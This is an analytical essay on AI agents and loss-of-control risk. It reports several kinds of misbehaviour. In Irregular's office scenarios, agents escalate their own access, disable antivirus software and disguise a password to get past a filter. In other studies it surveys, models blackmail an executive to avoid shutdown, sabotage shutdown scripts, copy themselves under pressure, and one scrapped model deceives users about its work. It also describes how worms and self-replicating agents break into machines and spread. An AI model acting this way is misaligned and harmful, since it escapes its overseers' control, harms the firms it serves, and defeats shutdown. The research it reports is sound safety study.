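The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025 for *The State of AI in 2025*. Twenty-three percent said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with agents. No more than 10 percent said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in any one business function, such as finance or IT. The 23 percent includes companies with one agent in one department as well as any that have handed over all their paperwork.

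Even among programmers, many did not use AI agents at work in 2025. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received more than 49,000 responses to its survey that year. About 31 percent of those who answered the question on agents used them at work at least occasionally, including 14 percent who used them daily. Another 38 percent had no plans to start.

Official statistics have better samples but are based on a vaguer question. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The figure covers many kinds of AI, so it includes firms that only use AI to transcribe meetings.

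All three surveys predate Dots and Muse, and current figures are probably a good deal higher. Even up-to-date headline figures would be of limited help in assessing the scenario, because they don't measure what matters for the clerk's firm: how many agents can act without anyone's approval, on how many machines and with which privileges.

### How much code AI writes

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In February 2026 the finance chief of its parent company, Alphabet, put the share at about half. The share roughly doubled in those sixteen months and is probably higher now.

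Such percentages depend heavily on how a company counts. In *AI in Software Engineering at Google* (2024), Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk gave a formula for code that programmers complete with AI suggestions:

AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + characters typed by hand)

By this measure, AI's share was already about 50 percent in mid-2024, several months before Pichai's "more than a quarter", so the two figures presumably measure different things. The formula counts the characters programmers accept, even if they later delete them. If a programmer types 400 characters, accepts 600 from the AI and later deletes 500 of those 600, the AI's share is 60 percent by the formula, but AI wrote only 20 percent of the finished code.

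Researchers who study public code can't watch it being written, so they look for signs of AI in the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions (short, named pieces of a program) from human ones in the programming language Python. To get examples of AI code, they had one model describe human-written functions in plain English and another write new functions from the descriptions. They applied the classifier to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of the new Python functions contributed by programmers in the United States at the end of 2024.

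Another method is to count the labels that some agents add to their work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4 percent of public contributions on GitHub. This is close to a minimum for AI's share, because it covers only one product and misses work whose label a programmer has removed. A classifier, by contrast, can overestimate or underestimate the share, because it may mistake tidy human code for AI code and miss AI code that a person has edited.

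How much people check AI-generated code is harder to establish. Google says engineers review its AI-generated code, which could mean an hour's study or a glance. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 programmers for a report it published in January 2026. Ninety-six percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar has a commercial interest in such a result, but the gap is about what one would expect when people can produce code much faster than before but can't read it any faster.

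### Two rewrites

For decades, the usual advice to software companies was never to rewrite a large program from scratch, because doing so took years and replaced old bugs with new ones. Two projects from 2026 show how much more practical such rewrites have become.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

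That comes to about 48,600 lines a day. SmartBear, which sells code-review tools, advises reviewers to read no more than about 500 lines an hour, based on a study of programmers at Cisco. At that rate, reading a program of Bun's size takes 1,070 hours, or about 27 working weeks for one person. Twelve people reading full time could just about have kept up. One supervisor could not have read most of the code carefully as it was written, so confidence in the result has to come largely from something other than reading the code.

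When AI translates an existing program, programmers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate whenever the answers differ. This makes a rewrite a much easier job for AI than a new program of the same length. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of or a machine generated. They are good at catching ordinary mistakes but much worse at catching a deliberately hidden function that stays inactive until it receives an unusual input.

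GitHub's project was slower. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work, with the support of a team. Three full-time reviewers could have carefully read all the code at that pace, roughly 7,500 lines a day.

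The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the work would once have taken a team a year or two. If a team of six cost $200,000 a person each year, the total would have been $1.2 million to $2.4 million, ten to twenty times the AI bill. This comparison leaves out the pay of the people who worked on the new version. At those prices, a firm might replace an old program that it would otherwise have kept for another decade.

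Both programs also help run agents. Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, uses it to run Claude Code, and GitHub's software connects the Copilot agent to its tools. AI has therefore rewritten part of the software between AI models and the machines they work on. Checks on what an agent may do often belong in that software, so it deserves more careful review than most code.

### Pressure to replace insecure software

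Cheap rewriting would change things slowly if owners were content with the software they had. The discovery of security flaws by AI could give them a reason to hurry:

1. Most software contains many security flaws, because its makers were in more of a hurry to sell it than to secure it.
2. AI makes flaws cheap to find, for attackers as well as for owners.
3. Repairing flaws one at a time leaves plenty for an attacker to use.
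4. Owners therefore need to replace old software, and faster than human programmers can write new software.
5. They will use AI to write the replacement, and will have little time to check it.

The third step is less obvious than the others. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and an attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding each of them within a year. The attacker then has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one. If the owner repairs half of the flaws, that chance only falls to 87 percent. The owner has to repair 189 of them to bring it below 20 percent.

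A rewrite can remove many flaws at once. Microsoft and Google have each reported that around 70 percent of the serious security bugs in some of their largest products were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Programmers often move to Rust because its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects most such errors before the program runs. But in the example, removing 70 percent of the flaws would leave 60, and the attacker would still have a 70 percent chance of finding one. The new code would also have its own flaws. Even the most carefully written software has turned out to contain serious ones, so replacement helps but doesn't solve the problem completely.

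The example exaggerates the danger in some respects. An attacker who finds one flaw may still have to get through several other defences before reaching anything valuable. Owners can use the same AI models to search for flaws before they release a program, use AI to watch for intruders, and remove features that nobody uses. Some will take a vulnerable system off the internet until they have a safe replacement. Hurried patching can also cause failures, and US officials blamed it for one of the outages of November 2026.

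The last step seems the weakest. A firm that replaces its software because it fears attack has a strong reason to check the new version, and may well distrust AI-written code until somebody has reviewed it. The pressure to replace software will probably be worst for small firms with old, specialised programs and no programmers. They can't judge the replacement, which was often true of the original too.

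### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can let people rely on a program without trusting whoever wrote it. An AI writes a proof of a precise statement about the program, such as "no input can make this program read memory that doesn't belong to it". A proof checker, a comparatively small and well-understood program, then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, whether the AI was careless or was trying to deceive someone.

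Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for almost all software. Specialists spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, with only about 9,000 lines of code. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

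The proved statements are narrower than those for seL4, whose specialists proved that the code does exactly what its full specification requires. In one of Anthropic's examples, the proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their input is no longer than a set size. No amount of ordinary testing could give the same guarantee within those limits.

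Someone still has to choose the right statement to prove. Suppose an AI writes the clerk's new invoicing program with a hidden function that sends every thousandth payment to the wrong account. The program could do this without any memory errors, so a proof of memory safety would be valid and the firm would still lose money. A stronger statement, that the program pays only accounts on an approved list, would rule out the hidden function. A person has to think of that statement and keep the AI from editing the list.

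Machine-checked proofs therefore weaken the argument about hurried replacement, especially for libraries whose correct behaviour is easy to define. They help much less with agents. A proof can show that the software around an agent never lets it delete a file without approval, but nobody knows how to state precisely, let alone prove, that a model with hundreds of billions of weights will do only what the clerk would want.

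### Agents on top of programs

AI replaces less existing software than marketing about the end of apps suggests. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts how a dot that the journalist Casey Newton tested helped to complete an insurance broker's document by finding a lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents. Each step relied on existing software. The dot replaced some of Newton's clicking and reading, but not the email program, the websites or the documents. Somebody also still maintains each of the 4,000 apps that Dots can reach.

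Ordinary code also has advantages that agents are unlikely to match. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. An agent that handles 99 percent of invoices correctly still gets ten wrong in every thousand, and it needs a large model to run. A sensible firm would have AI write an invoicing program once, test it, and use an agent only for the few invoices the program can't read. The firm would still rely on AI, but mostly through ordinary code that AI had written.

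Operating systems still control what agents can access. Microsoft (2025) described separate accounts for agents on Windows, with limited permissions that the user can withdraw at any time. Agents that integrate with Windows must be signed by a trusted source, so that Microsoft can block bad ones. When an agent requests a file or a system setting, part of Windows checks its permission and logs the request, according to TechSpective (2025). By June 2026, Microsoft was adding isolated sessions in which a firm's administrators can restrict the files an agent may use (Microsoft, 2026). According to OpenAI, administrators can also limit its GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, to approved websites and desktop applications.

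All of this weakens the case that firms have become dependent on agents, but it has much less bearing on the access agents have. If the invoicing program is still there and the clerk still knows how to use it, the firm can stop using the agent and still pay its bills. But an agent that logs in to the program can make any payment the clerk can, and so can do as much damage as an agent that has replaced the program. Operating system limits are valuable, but owners can relax them, and the argument from competition gives a reason to expect that many will. The description of Astra's controls presents this as normal, saying that teams "start with a limited configuration and expand access over time". Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* acknowledges that without the right controls, agents' activity can become difficult to attribute, contain or govern.

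Dependence is also likely to grow where nobody is measuring it. The old version of Bun still exists, for example, but it falls further behind with every change to the new one, so a firm that wanted to go back would have more work to redo each month. A useful survey would ask firms how long they could operate with all their agents switched off, and whether anyone on the staff could maintain their AI-written programs without AI. The length of time matters more than the number of agents, because a firm that could last a year would have little to fear from removing one of its many agents, while a firm that could last only two days would be in trouble even if it used just one.

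Better surveys of this kind still couldn't show what an AI would do with its access. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. If OpenAI had used the newer model, the apps, permissions and number of subscribers might at first have been the same.

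## Experiments on AI that copies itself between computers

When people install an agent, it runs only on the machines they chose. To spread by intrusion, it would have to break into other machines, then either control them remotely or launch working copies of itself on them. Researchers have tested parts of this process since 2023, and in 2026 two teams tested break-ins and copying together.

### Copying weights or installing another model

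A complete copy of an agent includes both the model's weights and the software that connects the model to its tools. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can often copy both, because they are on a disk that it can read. An agent that runs on Claude or GPT would normally have to steal the weights first, because they stay on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

Such an agent can still pass on its task by installing an open-weight model on the new machine, but the new agent has the abilities and tendencies of the installed model. For example, if Claude installs Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the next break-in depends on Qwen's skill, and Qwen might refuse to attempt it. Anthropic also couldn't switch Qwen off.

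Most early tests measured whether an AI agent could install a model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR had agents set up a small open-weight model, such as Mistral-7B, instead of copying their own, according to Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*.

### Tests of separate skills

The early name for this danger was "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the term for an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges.

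In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a test of the skills a model needs to copy itself between computers. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, starting a model on new hardware, and keeping it running. According to the summary in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families.

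A model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time meets this threshold, because its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so no agent had to carry out the whole sequence.

The Institute later reported that models' measured ability had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, and that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. AI companies gave the ability less weight in their safety policies over time. Air and colleagues write that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had stopped doing so by 2026, and that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

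### The Fudan University studies

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether an AI agent could start a working copy of itself when told to. The agent had to carry out the whole copying process but did not have to break into another computer. The researchers used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters. After early trials with two connected computers, they ran the main tests on one isolated machine with enough hardware for two agents. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the program that ran its own model, and so stopped itself.

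Llama had only ten trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a response to the study, also points to statistical gaps, and objects that the agents did little more than copy files, run them and check for errors. Both objections are fair, but if copying is that simple, weak models can do it too.

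The follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), seems to confirm this. The researchers tested 32 models with 1.7 billion to 123 billion parameters. They gave each agent credentials for a second container, a closed-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same server. They left out some of the required software, so the agent had to discover what was missing. A trial counted as a success if both the model and the agent's program were running in the new container and answered a message.

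Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two succeeded seven times each, and one with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. This threshold is again generous, since a model with a 10 percent success rate per trial would meet it about 65 percent of the time. A larger limitation is that the agents had permission to use the second container. The study shows that many models could copy themselves to a computer they already had access to, but not that they could gain that access.

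### Palisade's break-in and copying study

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research lab, asked whether an AI agent could break into a computer and copy itself there without help. They tested four Qwen models, which copied their own weights, and six Claude and GPT models, which couldn't access their own weights and installed the largest of the four Qwen models instead.

The target machine ran a web application with one easily exploited security flaw. The machine had no defences and had the hardware to run the model. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack but not what the flaw was. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered a request. The table gives the results for five of the ten models, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

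| Model | Model it installed | Runs in which it took over the target | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
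| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

News reports emphasised the rise from 6 to 81 percent. The rise is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show whether, or by how much, the Claude models improved at breaking in, because the targets were so easy to enter that Opus 4 already took them over every time. Opus 4 usually failed afterwards, when it had to move about 119 gigabytes of weights and get the model to run. Most of the measured progress was therefore in installing complicated software on an unfamiliar computer, a skill that developers have strong commercial reasons to improve.

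Refusals also affect the figures. Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40 runs, too few to make much difference. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82, so its reported success rate of 33 percent falls to 15 percent if refusals count as failures. Excluding refusals makes sense for estimating what an attacker could do by trying repeatedly, but less sense for estimating how often a model would copy itself when asked.

In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave each target a different security flaw. They started the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Canadian machine with a single set of instructions. It broke into the American machine, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy did the same to the Indian one. The three moves took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention,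 and the final copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

In a 2024 study, Pan and colleagues had already observed copies making further copies, but on a machine the agents were allowed to use. In Palisade's run, the AI had to break into computers that were physically far apart, but Air and colleagues had chosen each target in advance, and they describe only one such chain. If each move had the 33 percent success rate from the main tests, three in a row would succeed about 4 percent of the time. In another series of tests, with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first machine to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Each machine had a different flaw, so the copying may not have caused the fall.

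### A worm that adapts to its targets

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so computer owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it exploits. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a worm could use an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine, and run that model on computers it had taken over. They withheld the model's name and other details that would help someone build such a worm. They describe the model as an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

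The researchers built a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, such as outdated software or a default password. They released the worm from an additional machine and left it alone for seven days. They ran the experiment 15 times. They counted a machine as fully infected when the worm gained administrator rights and started an independent agent on it. On several occasions the worm changed its own code after a failure, so the researchers didn't trust its records and also checked each machine from outside.

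On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started an agent on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. Only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and the failures were usually due to faulty code written by the model. The worm still spread because agents on other machines could try again until one succeeded.

The worm could also use flaws that its model had never seen in training. Guan and colleagues planted flaws that became public in April and May 2026 on three additional machines, and gave the worm access to published information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An owner who repairs every flaw within a few weeks of its announcement might therefore still be too slow.

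Only 5 of the 33 infected machines were set up to represent ones with a suitable graphics processor, so agents on the rest would have to rely on a model running elsewhere. In the main runs, even the agents on those five used a shared pool of processors that the researchers provided, so the runs didn't test whether the worm could install its own model as it spread. In a separate test, the worm installed its model in 22 of 32 attempts. Part of the worm's success was due to special tools that the researchers wrote for installing the agent, after the model repeatedly made mistakes at that stage.

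### Why 13,000 copies in 12 hours is an upper bound

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* also describes a public simulator that Palisade built to show how far such agents might spread. The simulator uses the success rates and times from the experiments, lets every copy make further copies, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit, not a realistic estimate.

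A simple formula gives nearly the same number. If every copy attacks one new machine in each round and succeeds with probability s, the average number of copies after n rounds is:

copies = (1 + s)ⁿ

Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If a round lasts 45 minutes, 12 hours contain 16 rounds. With an 81 percent success rate, the number of copies multiplies by 1.81 each round, reaching 1.81¹⁶, or about 13,300. Because growth compounds, changing one assumption can lower this estimate by almost its full amount.

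| Assumption | Average number of copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| Every attack has an 81 percent chance of success | About 13,300 |
| Defenders remove a quarter of the copies each round | About 130 |
| The original agent succeeds 81 percent of the time, but its copies 19 percent | About 65 |
| Only one target in ten has a flaw the agent can use | 3 or 4 |

The unlimited supply of vulnerable machines matters most, because an agent outside the laboratory would have to find computers that it could reach, that had a flaw it could exploit, and that had enough hardware to run the model. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test it on a large scale. Halstead and Righetti (2026) similarly argue in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that, for worms that destroy data, the hard part is finding a way to take over widely used software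 remotely, with high privileges and without any action by the user. Palisade's agents didn't need such an exploit, because the researchers had built each target to be vulnerable.

The simulation also seems to treat Claude's copies as if they were Claude. In the experiment they were Qwen, which succeeded 19 percent of the time on the same target. Using that rate for the copies reduces the total to about 65. If Claude installed the more successful 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the total would be about 240. The copies could keep Claude's abilities by continuing to use Anthropic's servers, but then Anthropic could cut them off.

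Defenders could limit the spread if they acted quickly. If 81 percent of attempts to copy succeeded, defenders would need to remove about 45 percent of the copies every 45 minutes to stop the number from growing. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. The projection is therefore a poor forecast of the number of copies, but it gives defenders a reason to prefer automatic defences if an agent ever finds many easy targets.

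Guan and colleagues' worm spread much more slowly than the formula would suggest, partly because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each machine. It took about five days to reach half of a network in which every machine was vulnerable. The number of infected machines grew at a roughly constant rate at first, then levelled off as the worm ran out of easy targets. Faster hardware would shorten the time spent on each machine but would not increase the number of vulnerable machines.

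### What later experiments have answered

Critics of the Fudan study objected that the researchers had given their agents access to the second container. Palisade addressed this objection by making its agents break in, but critics raised several others about its study.

The researchers had planted one simple flaw on each target. A month later, Guan and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by using a much wider range of flaws, many of which real attackers exploit, and the worm had to work out which one each machine had. But they still put a flaw on every machine. Neither team tested a network in which most computers are secure and the agent has to find the exceptions, which would be closer to a well-run company's network.

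Nobody was defending the machines either. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results with "even a medium level of monitoring". The worm experiment didn't test this, because its network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The consulting firm Forrester, in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, thinks the worm would probably have been easy to detect outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it left consistent traces, but they had deliberately given it no means of hiding, which an attacker might add.

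Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expected the transfer of a large model to attract attention. Moving 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes on a fast office network (one gigabit per second), and there is no obvious reason for a clerk's computer to receive that much data. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models. A better answer is that the worm is designed so that most infected machines don't need a copy of the weights. But those machines must keep exchanging messages with one that has a copy, and defenders could detect or block the messages.

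Another criticism is that the models that copied themselves were small. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive quoted by Live Science, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources, though how much hardware the strongest models need is disputed. In the 2026 experiments, a model running on a single graphics processor was able to spread between undefended machines. This counters the narrower objection that any model small enough to move would be too weak to spread. Small models might still fail against better defences, but the worm's most common failure was faulty code, which newer models tend to produce less often.

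For loss of control, the most important criticism of these experiments is that researchers told the agents to spread. Air and colleagues say that they measured ability, not inclination. This hardly matters for a worm that a criminal releases, because the criminal would give the same instruction. But an AI that spreads against the wishes of everyone responsible for it would need both the ability and the inclination, and the main Fudan, Palisade and worm results are evidence only of the ability.

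There is some evidence that AI agents will copy themselves without being told to. Pan and colleagues (2025) gave agents an unrelated task in an environment that contained signs of a planned shutdown, and in some cases the agent copied itself without an explicit instruction. Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Air and colleagues, found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a system for running more copies. In both experiments, the researchers arranged the pressure and supplied the access. An agent that copies itself onto a machine it already has permission to use may be acting against its owners' wishes, but it hasn't broken into a computer.

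## Tests of hacking skill and of acting without permission

The copying experiments did not show whether agents can break into software that somebody has tried to secure, or whether they take access without permission. A model could be very good at breaking in but never do it uninvited, or it could try constantly and nearly always fail.

### Turning a known flaw into a break-in

Most flaws in a program only make it crash. An attacker still has to work out how to turn the crash into control of the machine. Security researchers call this step exploitation, and specialists have always found it hard. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents do it.

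The test used 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the problem and an input that triggers it. It had two hours to make the target run code it shouldn't. To prove success, it had to submit a secret text, called a flag, that it could not otherwise read. A second AI then checked whether the agent had used the flaw it was given. Anthropic and OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block such requests.

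| Model | Flags captured | Captured using the given flaw | Of those, still successful with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, or 17 percent, but some can't lead to a break-in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers think 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can. If they are right, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of the exploitable flaws.

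The last column matters more to a computer's owner, because modern software normally runs with those defences on. The defences stopped more than two thirds of Mythos Preview's successful attacks. The remaining 45 worked on 5 percent of all the flaws. Even that low rate is worrying for a firm with a lot of old software. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance with each of 50 known flaws, it would get in through at least one of them 92 percent of the time.

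Exploitation was also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or roughly $260 per success, counting failed attempts. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task, but those filters work only while OpenAI runs the model.

In 90 runs, GPT-5.5 captured the flag through a different flaw from the one it was given. Usually the agent had come across a better flaw nearby, but in some runs it decided that the assigned one was useless and searched for another. This counts as skill, and it happened on machines built for the purpose. (OpenAI's agents were working on difficult ExploitGym problems when they attacked Hugging Face.)

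### How big a jump Mythos Preview was

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Sceptics suspected that the company was exaggerating the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploitation, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

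It was much less clear that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used and heavily audited software for transferring data. The maintainers had already searched curl with other AI tools.

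Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and more accurately identified which flaws were serious. A fair test would give an older and a newer model the same code and budget. The jump in exploitation alone is troubling for owners, because it shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attack that uses it.

### Whole networks and newer models

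Taking over a firm's computers requires more than breaking into one program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can carry an attack through a simulated company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with some access to them.

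By September 2026, OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to have reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy. This level means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reports that in testing, Astra used a web page to run commands on the computer running the browser. It also went from an ordinary account to full administrator's rights on a hardened operating system.

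Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra also had a perfect score on ExploitBench. That benchmark has only 41 flaws, all in Chrome's JavaScript engine and chosen because attackers could probably exploit them, but it leaves the standard defences on. By the autumn, therefore, the defences that had stopped most of the ExploitGym attacks in May offered little reassurance.

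AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models on hacking tasks by four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, or somewhat later because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend.

### Agents that meet an obstacle

Skill says little about what an agent does when a machine refuses it access. The security company Irregular built a network for a fictional firm, gave agents routine office jobs and put obstacles in their way. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes three scenarios:

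- A user asked for a fact from a document that the research agents' account could not open. The agent in charge kept rejecting its assistant's report that access was denied, until the assistant found a flaw in the document system and gave itself an administrator's access.
- Antivirus software blocked a file that a user had asked a backup agent to download. The agent found an administrator's password in an unrelated file and used it to turn the antivirus software off.
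- A user asked two agents to publish a post containing a password. When a filter blocked the post, they disguised the password until it got through.

Nobody told the agents to hack anything, but the lead agent in the first scenario had orders not to take no for an answer, and the requests in the other two scenarios came from a malicious user. The agents arguably did roughly what the instructions implied. But Irregular points out that designers routinely write such instructions because they make agents more successful. That makes the result more relevant to an ordinary firm.

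The larger weakness is that Irregular does not name the models or give any rates. It says only that the agents mostly refused in the third scenario and that a refusal was likely in the second. The study is good evidence that such behaviour can arise in an office without anyone intending it, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 reports how often 16 leading models from several companies took harmful actions. In its best-known scenario, an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

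Anthropic had deliberately left the agents few other ways to reach their goals, so these results are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The models also may not have believed the scenario was real. In one version, Claude Opus 4 stated whether it thought so. It used blackmail 55 percent of the time when it said yes and 6.5 percent of the time when it said no.

All of those models are now old. Anthropic later reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a real improvement on the test, but the scenario is famous, so developers can train against it and models can recognise it.

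Palisade Research tested resistance to shutdown more directly in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. In a later version of the experiment, one model interfered in up to 97 percent of runs despite such an instruction.

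Two Google DeepMind researchers found that unclear priorities in the prompts, rather than self-preservation, explained at least some of the resistance to shutdown. The prompts told the models both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. An owner still has reason to worry if an off switch works only with carefully worded instructions.

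### What newer models do with explicit limits

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several situations where an agent could get past a restriction. OpenAI ran these tests without the extra safeguards that customers' agents have.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
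| A second AI has refused permission for an action | Trying to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The system denies access or shows a warning | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking problem has a shortcut through a machine that isn't a target | Attacking that machine | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board tells the agent to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |

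OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. It wrote the third after the Hugging Face incident and did not build matching training exercises. OpenAI did penalise cheating on other tasks during training, and the result suggests that the effect carried over.

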